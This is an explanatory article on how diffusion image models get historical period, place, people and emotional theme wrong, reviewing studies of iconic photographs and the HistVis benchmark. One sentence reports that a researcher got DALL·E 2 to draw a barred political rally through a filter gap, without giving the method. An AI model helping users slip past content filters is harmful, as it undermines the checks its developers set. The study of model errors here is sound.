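# Errors of era, place and emotional theme in AI-generated images of historical events

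## How image models produce pictures of the past

A text-to-image model is software that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of that company's tools alone at 4 billion images a week. Some of these pictures show the past. Google has added an image generator to Google Earth, and Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, presents it as a way to see what one's city looked like a century ago. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reproduces one of OpenAI's demonstration pictures from April 2026, a photobook of 1970s New York street scenes made to look like 35mm film.

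A generated historical image is a picture, made by an image model, that purports to show the past or looks like a record of it. It can have the wrong coat, street or mood and still look like a photograph. The data the models learn from and the results their training rewards help explain why.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the models that researchers have tested on historical subjects are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone can run and inspect. In training, an encoder first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers that keeps most of what the eye would notice. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that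 nothing of the picture remains visible. A neural network then receives the noisy grid together with the picture's caption and estimates the noise. Its score is the gap between the estimate and the truth:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $z_t$ is the noisy grid, $y$ is the caption, and $\tau_\theta$ is a text encoder that turns the caption into numbers. The letter $t$ counts steps of noise and is unrelated to the year in the picture.

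The system starts from random noise and, in each of some tens of steps, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise. A decoder then expands the clean grid into pixels. The prompt steers every step through cross-attention, which links regions of the picture to individual words. In an example in *CoCoNO* (2024), the words "cow" and "buffalo" link to the right animals. A word like "1935" does not correspond to a particular region, so presumably it can affect the picture only through things that tend to accompany it, such as film grain, hats and cars.

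One more ingredient, guidance, strengthens the pull of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with pictures that carried a class label, such as a breed of dog, and deleted the label from a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to estimate noise both with a label and without one. In a text-to-image model the caption takes the place of the label. During generation the system combines the two estimates:

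$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ sets the strength. If the estimate for some point is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a strength of 2 gives 0.9, so the formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026). It costs variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate guidance with three overlapping clouds of points, and as the strength rises each cloud shrinks into a smaller region further from the other two. They did not work on historical pictures. But if the same thing happens with "1930s", guidance would push a picture towards whatever most sets 1930s pictures apart from all others, and the lack of colour is an obvious candidate.

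### Captions from the web

The captions therefore matter, and they come mostly from web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest open collection of captioned images of its time, subsets of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. The researchers took images from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with each image's alt-text, a short description that a page's author can add for people who cannot see the image. They kept 5.85 billion of about 50 billion images.

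Schuhmann and colleagues filtered their image-text pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects pictures with language. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each round of training used a large batch of pairs and adjusted CLIP to place each image close to its own text, and far from the other texts in the batch, in a shared numerical space. Closeness in that space is called CLIP similarity. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for other languages.

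For each surviving pair, LAION-5B lists an identifier, a web address, the text, the image's size, the similarity score, and scores for watermarks and unsafe content, but it has no field for a date, a place or a photographer. The alt-text may supply them, but often it is little more than keywords. For example, the best match for the query "pink photo of Tokyo" has the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image". *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that the collection contains 700 million duplicates. A picture that many sites repost can therefore count many times.

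Suppose a scan of a photograph from 1936 enters this process with the text from its web page. The CLIP filter measures how well the text matches the picture, so a wrong date can pass if it suits the picture's look. The training formula scores only the noise estimate. When a user later types "1936", the text encoder turns the year into numbers that steer the result towards pictures with similar captions. No step checks the picture's date or place against an outside record, such as an archive's catalogue.

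The models still hold some information about time and place. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned from captions, to some extent, how to tell where a photograph was taken. A model often gets a period right because captions often do, but nothing in the process detects when the result is wrong.

Some systems released in 2026 can consult sources before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that first searches the web and reasons about the prompt. According to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026), Google's equivalent uses text and images from web search to render specific subjects more accurately. Such a system could look up a Viennese tram of 1936 before drawing one. However, the only check OpenAI describes on the finished picture is for breaches of its content policy, which would not catch a tram from the wrong decade.

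### What makes a photograph a record

Unlike a generated image, a photograph is formed by light from something that was in front of a camera. To use it as a historical record, people also need to know when and where it was taken, and by whom. *AnachroBench* (2026), a test of whether software notices modern objects in old photographs, draws on 8,456 photographs from the Library of Congress, the New York Public Library, Wikimedia Commons and a Korean public archive. It covers the years 1870 to 1929, partly because many photographs from that period have reliable dates and locations.

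Archives sometimes make mistakes, and photographers sometimes stage scenes. A historian who suspects either can ask where the photographer stood, what lay outside the frame, and what other pictures from that day show. These questions have no answers for a generated picture, because there was no scene. The picture dates from the day someone typed the prompt. OpenAI and Google now attach invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata, a standard label of origin, to their models' pictures. These help establish that a machine made the image, but they cannot link it to a historical event.

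### Five kinds of error

Generated pictures get the past wrong in several ways, and a model that does badly on one may do well on another.

An error of period, or anachronism, puts something from the wrong time into the scene. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) includes generated images with headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s.

Errors of place are harder to illustrate because many generated pictures have no identifiable location, rather than a wrong one. Malcolm Browne's 1963 photograph shows the monk Quang Duc burning himself to death in front of a crowd. When van Noord and Garcia (2025) requested this scene from Stable Diffusion for *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, the monk appeared alone, in surroundings that viewers could not identify. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also cite a 2023 study by Basu and colleagues in which prompts that named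 no country tended towards American imagery, although that study concerned the present day.

The theme of a picture is the emotional or political subject a viewer sees in it, such as protest or triumph. An image model can change the theme while keeping the objects. Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, gave DALL·E 2 the prompt "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the photograph of a lone man in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The model returned a picture of a soldier looking proudly at a tank.

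Errors about people involve the ethnicity, sex, age or social standing of those shown. Van Noord and Garcia found that prompts with the word "migrant" never produced an image of a white subject, even when the prompt was "Migrant Mother", the title of Dorothea Lange's 1936 portrait of a destitute American mother.

A default style is the medium or look that a model gives a period when the prompt doesn't specify one. Offert, for example, wanted just a colour photograph of a 1935 parade, but the image came out in the hues of early Kodachrome slide film. A default style is an error only in a loose sense. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić point out that it need not get any fact wrong, though it can reinforce ideas about how a period is "supposed" to look.

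A single picture can contain several errors. "Laocoön and His Sons" is an ancient sculpture of a father and his sons in mortal agony. When Offert asked DALL·E 2 for an image of it, the model produced a serene Black family. The loss of the agony and the change of people probably have different causes. Offert traces the change of people to a measure that OpenAI had added to reduce bias, separate from what the model learned from captions.

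How easily a researcher can identify an error also depends on what the prompt refers to. Van Noord and Garcia use the media scholar David Perlmutter's 1998 distinction between discrete and generic icons. A discrete icon is one extremely famous photograph of one event, such as the children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. A generic icon is a type of scene that recurs in many different photographs, such as a polar bear on melting ice. Researchers can compare a generated version of a discrete icon with the original photograph, but a generic scene has no original, so they first have to establish what was typical of the time and place. Van Noord and Garcia tested only 26 discrete icons. They suspect that image generators may have developed generic icons of their own, which nobody had yet catalogued.

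### Black and white, and marble

Offert makes a broader claim about the idea of history implicit in CLIP and the models that depend on it. He writes, polemically, that for these models the recent past is "literally black and white, and the distant past is ...". Models learn about the past only through the media that survive from it, and they treat the look of each period's media as the look of the period itself.

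In one experiment, Offert used a search engine based on CLIP to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for images of the Holocaust. It returned some documentary photographs by the US Army, but also a 1980 photograph of volcanic lava and a 1995 photograph of several pairs of shoes. Offert takes this as a sign that CLIP had learned the visual language of Holocaust memory, including its metaphors. All the results were black and white, but this is suggestive at most, since he does not report how much of the museum's photography is black and white.

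The 1935 parade is better evidence. On both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Offert found it difficult or impossible to get a colour photograph of a fascist parade that did not imitate old film or a colourised print, unless he added several more keywords. Models of that generation could readily draw an impossible subject, such as an astronaut on a horse, but had trouble separating a period from its medium. Prompts for named events, such as "Tank Man, 1989", failed differently, in that the images lost the event's meaning.

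Content rules also limit what image models produce. OpenAI barred "fascism" and many other political terms from DALL·E 2 prompts. Offert argues that the rules cut the model off from parts of the historical record, but I think they cut off only the user.

In October 2022, Offert got DALL·E 2 to produce a picture of a mass rally with red flags through a gap that OpenAI closed soon afterwards, so the model had clearly learned what such a rally looked like. OpenAI's current system screens prompts before generation and checks pictures afterwards. According to its system card, the two layers together caught 96.1% of forbidden pictures in standard mode when tested with deliberately provocative prompts. The card gives no figure for legitimate historical prompts that these layers block.

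Offert ran only a few trials, by hand, on models from 2021 and 2022, but several of his claims can be tested more rigorously. To test for default styles, researchers can keep an activity constant, change only the period, and count the styles that appear, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did with three later models. Their count cannot settle the point about marble, because their periods begin in the 17th century and their list of styles does not include sculpture. Offert does not describe a marble picture either, and his one ancient subject produced a picture of a family. To test whether pictures of named events lose the events' meaning, researchers can ask people who have not seen the prompts which event and theme they recognise, as van Noord and Garcia did in part of their study. To measure the effect of content rules, researchers can count refusals over a fixed list of ordinary historical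 prompts.

CLIP's contribution to these errors is harder to isolate. Some models use a different text encoder, T5, to process the prompt. Comparing the two encoders would help, but a model that uses T5 may still have been trained on pictures selected with CLIP.

Offert concedes that people, too, picture the past through the media that survive from it. Images that show the 1930s in black and white may therefore reflect the archives fairly. Counting styles can show how strongly models default to one, but not whether that default is a fault. Offert's political conclusion that fascism "can simply not return" in the world these models depict is an interpretation that experiments on the models alone could not confirm or refute.

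## Twenty-six famous photographs requested from Stable Diffusion

Offert's picture of a proud soldier beside a tank was a single image from one model. Van Noord and Garcia requested the same photograph, Tank Man, 300 times from two models, did the same for 25 other iconic photographs, and measured the results in three ways. They wanted to know whether a photograph's fame gives it extra weight in a text-to-image model, as it does for people who make and look at pictures. Their data also bear on how often a picture looks like a famous event when someone requests that event by name.

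### The photographs and the prompts

For Saleh and van Noord (2022), an iconic photograph is one that people across social groups and generations recognise, connect with a specific historical event and find emotionally meaningful. The 26 photographs come from earlier research by Smits and Ros. They range from Dorothea Lange's Migrant Mother and Robert Capa's falling soldier, both from 1936, to the 2015 photograph of two-year-old Alan Kurdi lying dead on a beach. *Distant reading 940,000 online circulations of 26 iconic photographs* documents how often such pictures appeared on the web between 1995 and 2020. Van Noord and Garcia acknowledge that the list leans heavily towards the United States. They checked that all 26 photographs are in LAION-5B.

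Van Noord and Garcia used three prompts for each of the 26 photographs: its usual name, such as "Migrant Mother"; the name in a template, "A photograph of Migrant Mother"; and a description without the name, "Photograph of destitute mother with her children". They generated 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and another 50 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and kept all 7,800 images. They set the guidance fairly high to make both models follow the prompts closely.

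Of the 26 descriptions, 21 name a person, a place or an event, like "Tiananmen Square" or "the Kent State University campus". The description for Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara names Guevara but no setting. The one for Migrant Mother gives no date or country and doesn't mention the Great Depression, so an image of a destitute mother in some other decade would still match it.

### Tracing pictures back to the training data

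The cleanest way to measure a photograph's influence would be to delete it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of billions of images would take too much computation. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) instead gave a trained Stable Diffusion model a few minutes of extra training on a single picture, such as one of a cat, or on a handful of pictures in one style. Any image of that cat that the altered model then generated must have been influenced by the added picture. They repeated this more than 18,000 times and generated over four million images, each with at least one known influence. They used these pairs to train a detector to place a generated picture close to the picture that had influenced it, and far from others, in a numerical space like CLIP's.

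The detector then turns closeness into a share of influence over a whole database of candidate pictures:

$$P_i = \frac{\max\left(0,\; e^{(s_i - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\right)}{\sum_j \max\left(0,\; e^{(s_j - s_{\max})/\tau} - \lambda\right)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the closeness of candidate $i$ to the generated picture, and $s_{\max}$ is the closeness of the best match. The constant $\tau$ controls how steeply the score drops for weaker matches, and $\lambda$ sets the scores of the weakest to zero. Wang and colleagues fitted both constants to their data. The shares add up to 100%, so a photograph's score depends on what else is in the database. Adding a second copy of a photograph, for example, lowers the first copy's share.

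Van Noord and Garcia used a database of one million random LAION images plus the 26 iconic photographs. They ran the detector on the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, averaged the scores over the 50 images for each prompt, and counted a photograph as influential if its average reached 1%. That threshold is far above the 0.0001% each picture would get if a million pictures shared the score equally.

When the prompt was the name alone, 8 of the 26 photographs counted as influential on the images meant to reproduce them. The number was also 8 with the template, though not exactly the same ones, and 18 with the descriptions. Joe Rosenthal's photograph of marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima did well with all three kinds of prompt, with shares of 33%, 60% and 51%. Korda's portrait had a share below 1% when the prompt was its title, "Guerrillero heroico", and 69% when the prompt named Che Guevara. Seven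 photographs never reached 1%, including the burning monk and Eddie Adams's picture of an execution in Saigon.

I doubt the detector can show that a good description brings out a photograph's hidden influence, and one of the paper's own examples suggests why. Kevin Carter's 1993 photograph shows a starving child on the ground with a vulture behind. Its name, "Vulture and the little girl", led to no attribution, while its description led to a share of 21%. The pictures made from the description contained a child and a vulture but did not share the photograph's composition or look, and van Noord and Garcia accept that the detector seems to respond mainly to content of this kind. A model trained without Carter's photograph might have scored equally well.

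Wang and colleagues are cautious about their detector too. It works best on models whose extra training used a few related pictures. For models given extra training on 1,000 unrelated pictures, success on the main test was a poorer guide to success on the harder task. Influence spread over billions of images is even further from what the detector was trained on. The experiment also lacks scores for obscure photographs of the same events, requested in the same way, so it can't show whether fame raises the scores.

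### How close the pictures come to the originals

The second analysis drops the question of cause and measures resemblance. Van Noord and Garcia calculated two averages of CLIP similarity. The first, icon2group, compares the iconic photograph $I$ with the $N$ pictures $G_j$ generated for it:

$$\text{icon2group} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\cos(I, G_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two pictures occupy the same direction in CLIP's space and falls as they differ. Three pictures with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.7. The other average, ingroup, leaves the photograph out and compares the generated pictures with one another, over all pairs:

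$$\text{ingroup} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j \neq k}\cos(G_j, G_k)$$

A high ingroup score means the model keeps producing similar pictures. If a famous photograph dominated the model's output, both scores should be high.

For comparison, van Noord and Garcia entered the same prompts into Google Images and Have I Been Trained, a tool for searching LAION-5B, and took up to 50 pictures per prompt from each.

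| Source of pictures | icon2group: name | icon2group: template | icon2group: description | ingroup: name | ingroup: template | ingroup: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.735 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Google Images | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| LAION-5B search | 0.670 | 0.538 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

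The sharp drop in the last row is an artefact of the scoring. The LAION search returned nothing for several descriptions, and van Noord and Garcia scored each empty result as zero.

*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) provides a rough scale for interpreting similarities such as 0.65 or 0.75. It compared reference pictures of famous paintings, album covers, films and similar works, and found an average similarity of about 0.85 between pictures of the same work and 0.47 between pictures of different works. A cut-off of 0.7 kept about 96% of the true matches and fewer than 1% of the false ones. On average, pictures requested by name fall a little below this cut-off, and pictures requested by description are just above it. The scale may not apply exactly to news photographs or to another version of CLIP.

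With the descriptions, the models score 0.745 and 0.735, almost level with Google's 0.754, and Van Noord and Garcia call the generated images highly similar to the originals. I would make a weaker claim, because the Google results include book covers, related photographs and portraits of the photographers, so 0.75 is the score of a mixed set of images. The measure is also insensitive to much of what makes a picture historically right. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces far better images than 1.4 but scores slightly lower on two of the three prompts. CLIP is also poor at recognizing dates, so a modern coat on a figure from 1945 may barely lower the score.

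Averages also hide variation. An average score of 0.65 could come from 50 pictures that all miss by a little, or from a few near-copies among many unrelated scenes, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić instead count the share of pictures above the cut-off.

When Stable Diffusion 3.5 gets only a photograph's name, its images resemble one another (an ingroup score of 0.85) much more than they resemble the photograph (0.652). The model consistently produces similar images, but they usually don't match the photograph.

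Van Noord and Garcia find this surprising, because searching LAION-5B by name returns many pictures like the original. They suspect that the photograph is lost during data processing or training. That may be right, but the LAION results score only 0.670 on average, barely above the two models' scores. A search for "Migrant Mother" or "Tank man" in the training data probably returns some copies of the photograph along with many other images, and the models learn from all of them.

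### What the viewers saw

For the third analysis, van Noord and Garcia recruited eight volunteers who had not seen the generated images. They were 25 to 30 years old; four came from China, two from the Netherlands, and two had ties to the Philippines and the United States. The test used 52 randomly chosen Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, two for each photograph, with one generated from the photograph's name and the other from its description.

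The volunteers first chose the historical context of each picture from a list of five. They then chose a theme from war, protest, suffering, revolution, terror, triumph or none of these, and said whether they knew the photograph the picture was based on.

Respondents picked the right historical context in 55.8% of answers, compared with 20% expected from blind guessing. They did so 47% of the time for pictures made from names and 65% for pictures made from descriptions. They recognized the photograph itself much less often, at 13% for names and 26% for descriptions. The most frequent themes were suffering (23.8%) and war (22.7%).

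The 20% baseline is too low, which makes the models look better than they should. Van Noord and Garcia used a vision-language model, software that answers questions about pictures, to write two plausible wrong options and two clear mismatches for each picture. A volunteer who ruled out the mismatches and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. The software also wrote the wrong options to suit the generated picture, while the right option described the original event. If Stable Diffusion had drawn a scene from the wrong decade, the plausible wrong options would have had an advantage. This is a reasonable way to test whether a picture conveys the event, but it means that the difficulty of the options varied from picture to picture.

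The published percentages for individual photographs are all multiples of a sixth or a seventh, so it seems that only six or seven people answered about each picture. One person's answer moves a score by 14 to 17 percentage points. If half of all viewers would get a picture right, a sample of seven has a margin of error of about 37 points either way. Each score also covers only one picture, chosen at random from 50, so an unlucky draw could make a model look much worse than it is.

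The advantage of descriptions is slightly more solid across all 26 photographs. Scores for historical context rose for 14 photographs, fell for 7 and stayed the same for 5. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives an average gain of 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 34. The biggest fall was for the Saigon execution, from 86% to 14%, even though its description names both Saigon and the Vietnam War.

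"Historical context" also combines the event, its period and its place in a single answer, so the survey can't show whether someone who chose wrongly mistook the decade, the country or both. In a follow-up survey, the volunteers compared each picture with the original photograph and judged whether the people in the two pictures seemed to live in the same period. That survey had no question about place.

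There is no benchmark for the themes because nobody rated the original photographs. The volunteers saw suffering in many of the generated pictures, but the list includes a famine, a genocide and a concentration camp, so perfect copies might have scored much the same. The results therefore show which themes people saw, but not how often the theme was wrong. Some errors are still clear. For "Hijacked airplane", which refers to a photograph of the attacks of September 11, 2001, the most common answer was triumph, but it was terror when the prompt mentioned the twin towers.

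The recognition results also lack a baseline. Without knowing how many volunteers would have recognised the original photographs, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the model. Nobody recognised the generated versions of Luis Orlando Lagos's photograph of Salvador Allende on the last day of his presidency, or Yasushi Nagao's of the stabbing of the Japanese politician Inejiro Asanuma, but volunteers in their late twenties may never have seen the originals.

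### Four photographs

The results for four of the photographs show how differently a picture can go wrong.

| Photograph | Prompt | Right historical context | Most common theme | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant Mother | name | 0% | suffering | 0% |
| Migrant Mother | description | 0% | suffering | 0% |
| Tank Man | name | 33% | war | 0% |
| Tank Man | description | 100% | protest | 71% |
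| Accidental Napalm | name | 0% | suffering | 14% |
| Accidental Napalm | description | 71% | war | 29% |
| Holocaust survivors | name | 57% | suffering | 0% |
| Holocaust survivors | description | 86% | suffering | 29% |

Migrant Mother failed on context and recognition with both prompts, and nobody placed either picture in 1930s America. Yet the most common theme was suffering, which is presumably what most people would say of Lange's photograph. Similarly, viewers saw war in the generated versions of Capa's falling soldier, but almost nobody recognized the Spanish Civil War.

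The theme viewers saw in the Tank Man images depended on the prompt. The name of Jeff Widener's photograph contains only the words "tank" and "man", and viewers of the image generated from it most often chose war, which fits Offert's result. When the prompt described the column of tanks and Tiananmen Square, everyone identified the context, most chose protest, and 71% recognised the photograph. Stable Diffusion 3.5 could therefore draw the scene from a description, but not from the name alone.

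Accidental Napalm is Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of children fleeing an attack in Vietnam, with a badly burned girl at the centre. In the example that van Noord and Garcia discuss, Stable Diffusion replaced the girl with a soldier. They count this as an error of social status, though it also changes the subject's age and role, turning a victim of the war into a possible participant. The most common theme was suffering when the prompt gave the photograph's name and war when it gave a description. Both themes suit the original, so neither should be counted as an error.

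The fourth photograph shows prisoners in the bunks of the "little camp", a section of the Buchenwald concentration camp. The caption in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Former prisoners of the "little camp" in Buchenwald* dates it to April 16, 1945 and identifies the writer Elie Wiesel in the second row. Van Noord and Garcia credit it to Lee Miller, but the photographer was Harry Miller of the US Army Signal Corps, according to the Buchenwald Memorial's *The Liberated*. Consider the Source NY's *Enslaved Laborers, Buchenwald Concentration Camp* also lists a Private H. Miller.

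The Buchenwald Memorial says the bunks, gaunt faces and striped uniforms in pictures from the little camp became symbols of the Holocaust as a whole. Stable Diffusion instead drew elderly people in modern coats. Van Noord and Garcia attribute this to a bias towards the present. A simpler explanation is that "Holocaust survivors" is an ordinary phrase that also fits photographs of old people at recent commemorations. The picture is a defensible response to those two words, though it is wrong by decades as an image of 1945. Even so, 57% of the answers about the picture made from the name were counted as right. If that picture was one of those with modern coats, viewers connected it with the Holocaust despite the clothes, and a score for historical context can hide an error of period.

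The side-by-side comparison showed other changes to the people. Sex matched the originals best, partly because names like "Afghan girl" and "Falling man" specify it. When the prompt did not specify sex, the model drew men by default, which was often correct. The generated versions of Steve McCurry's "Afghan girl" came close to the original in pose and colour but never reproduced her green eyes, the photograph's best-known detail.

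### Why "migrant" outweighs Migrant Mother

Van Noord and Garcia mainly conclude that associations with single words override whatever influence a famous photograph has. Their leading example is "migrant", which never produced a white subject. "Tank" and "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games.

This fits how the models learn. Lange's photograph is one picture, plus any copies left after developers remove duplicates. The word "migrant" appears in the captions of a great many other pictures, most of them presumably recent news photographs. Training has no step that marks "Migrant Mother" as a title rather than a pair of ordinary words, so the model generates images that resemble the more numerous pictures.

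De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić have broader evidence for this. They took the titles of 767 well-known works, excluding any with a proper name, and used each as a prompt for five models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and Google's Imagen 4. For Stable Diffusion 2, they also compared how often the pictures evoked each work with various facts about the work. Among works with one definitive image, such as paintings and album covers, this rate had a correlation of 0.50 with the distinctiveness of the title, but only 0.16 with the number of related pictures in a sample of LAION. "The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" occur often in the data but almost never produced the famous image, because other captions use the same words.

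These correlations are for one model and use a public dataset in place of its actual training data. Only about 3% of the 767 works were news photographs. The study also tested the effect of wording directly by replacing one word of each title with a synonym, so that "The Scream" became "The Shriek". Among works with one definitive image, models still got right between 12% and 31% of those they had got right from the original title, depending on the model. The link between a title and its picture evidently depends on the exact words.

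Their experiment also helps to explain why descriptions worked so well for van Noord and Garcia. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested descriptions that did not name the work, its maker, the location or anything else that would identify it, and these did worse than titles. Most of van Noord and Garcia's descriptions contain such names, so their gain may come largely from "Che Guevara" and "Tiananmen Square", and less from the account of the scene. Names can't explain all of the gain, because the description for Alan Kurdi has no name, place or date in it, and everyone still chose the right context. The mention of a dead child on a beach was probably enough to pick it out from five options.

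Fame alone does not determine whether a model copies an image. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the two models in van Noord and Garcia's study, reproduced the details and structure of some well-known paintings. The model can therefore retain a particular image, but for most of the 26 photographs, the words in the prompt do not seem to retrieve one.

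A different prompt can sometimes reproduce the photograph. For PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI*, a journalist tried to remake famous photographs in March 2024 with Midjourney v6 and DALL·E 3. One prompt asked for a black-and-white image of a "migrant" mother looking into the distance, with two children hiding their faces, and ended with "1936". Midjourney produced what the journalist called a very recognizable version of Lange's photograph, apart from the hands. But DALL·E produced a comically bad result when the journalist gave it the title of Henri Cartier-Bresson's "Behind the Gare Saint-Lazare" and the year.

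This was a much looser test than van Noord and Garcia's. The journalist picked the best of four Midjourney images, knew what each was meant to be, and judged overall likeness without singling out ethnicity. Still, it shows that at least one model can produce a good likeness despite the word "migrant".

The study's own examples also pose a problem for the "migrant" explanation. The description of Lange's photograph uses the words "destitute mother", not "migrant". Yet van Noord and Garcia's published examples include pictures made from that description, and they report that none of their Migrant Mother examples depict white people. Either "destitute" has a similar effect, or the models associate poverty in general with people of colour. Both would be biases about people, but different from a bias attached to the word "migrant".

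### A better test

Changing the prompt one word at a time could settle this. A researcher could request "migrant mother", "poor mother", "mother" and "Dorothea Lange's Migrant Mother", each with and without "1936" and "California", and record the ethnicity, period and place shown in a few hundred pictures per prompt. If adding the year and the state fixes the period but not the ethnicity, the two errors have different sources.

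The test also needs photographs that aren't famous. There are usually little-known photographs of the same event as each iconic one, and researchers could describe those in equal detail. If the models came just as close to the obscure photographs as to the famous ones, the descriptions would explain the good results. To trace a difference back to training, researchers would need a model with public training data. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić note that the makers of the newer models they tested have not disclosed their training data, so even the presence of all 26 photographs in LAION-5B does not establish that Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned from them.

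More viewers would help, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić show that recruiting them is feasible. They had 300 people rate 1,000 pairs of pictures, with three ratings per pair. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a generated picture evoked the original work (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though this is an easier question than identifying a picture's theme. Van Noord and Garcia report no agreement figure. With 100 viewers per picture, the margin of error would shrink from about 37 points to 10. Using several pictures per prompt would matter at least as much, because adding viewers cannot make one random picture representative of 50.

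Viewers of the generated images should answer separate questions about when and where a scene takes place, in their own words before they see any options. A different group should answer the same questions about the original photographs, including what theme they see and whether they know the picture. Then a theme would count as wrong only where the two groups disagree, and a photograph that few people know would no longer count against the model.

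## Thirty thousand everyday scenes from the 17th to the 21st century

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić built their benchmark, HistVis, from everyday scenes instead of famous photographs and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They listed 100 activities they considered common to all periods, five in each of 20 categories such as music, agriculture and religion. They put each activity into the template "A person [activity] in the [time period]". The periods were the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st and five decades of the 20th: the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s.

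Three open models each generated ten images for each of the 1,000 prompts, producing 30,000 images. The models were SDXL (2023) and SD3 (2024), both versions of Stable Diffusion, and FLUX.1 Schnell (2024), a fast model from Black Forest Labs. The prompts don't specify a style, country or event, so any consistent difference between a model's 17th-century pictures and its 1930s pictures must come from the words for the period.

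### One medium per period

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić first counted styles. They trained an image classifier on pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection, and had it sort every generated image into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings or photographs. A measure of colourfulness then split the photographs into colour and monochrome, with sepia counted as monochrome. Their Visual Style Dominance score is the share of the most common style:

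$$\text{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t)$$

Here $P_m(s \mid t)$ is the proportion of model $m$'s images for period $t$ that have style $s$. If 930 of 1,000 images look like engravings, the score is 0.93. With six styles, the lowest possible score is about 0.17.

SDXL does score 0.93 for the 17th century, with engraving as the dominant style, and SD3 scores 0.82 for the 1910s, with monochrome photography. Both values come from the published version of the paper. The first version used another classifier, and its scores are typically two to nine points higher, with much the same pattern. Its full set also includes a second run of SDXL, with prompts that asked for photorealism:

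| Period | SD3 | FLUX.1 Schnell | SDXL | SDXL, photorealism requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting 0.88 | painting 0.90 | engraving 0.95 | engraving 0.85 |
| 18th century | painting 0.81 | painting 0.86 | engraving 0.91 | engraving 0.82 |
| 19th century | painting 0.66 | painting 0.60 | engraving 0.63 | engraving 0.53 |
| 20th century | colour photo 0.68 | colour photo 0.85 | illustration 0.37 | illustration 0.80 |
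| 21st century | colour photo 0.96 | colour photo 0.86 | illustration 0.85 | illustration 0.92 |
| 1910s | monochrome 0.84 | monochrome 0.77 | monochrome 0.71 | painting 0.80 |
| 1930s | monochrome 0.81 | monochrome 0.79 | monochrome 0.75 | painting 0.53 |
| 1950s | monochrome 0.55 | monochrome 0.51 | monochrome 0.68 | illustration 0.84 |
| 1970s | colour photo 0.87 | colour photo 0.93 | colour photo 0.35 | illustration 0.72 |
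| 1990s | colour photo 0.98 | colour photo 0.97 | illustration 0.52 | illustration 0.58 |

All three models draw the 1910s, 1930s and 1950s mainly as black-and-white photographs, so Offert's remark about a black-and-white recent past also holds for models newer than those he tried. But when the prompt named "the 20th century" instead of a decade, SD3 produced 63% colour photographs and 24% monochrome ones in the published figures, so the phrase seems to steer the model towards the century's later decades.

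The models' defaults may follow the photographic record for the 1950s. FLUX.1's pictures of that decade split almost evenly between monochrome (47%) and colour (46%), which De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić interpret as reflecting the real transition to colour film. The defaults fit the 19th century less well. Photographers then worked almost entirely without colour, yet colour photographs make up 31% of SD3's pictures of that century and 38% of FLUX.1's, so the medium itself is anachronistic in those pictures. The paper's first version describes photorealistic people before the 20th century as rare exceptions in these two models, which is hard to reconcile with shares of about a third.

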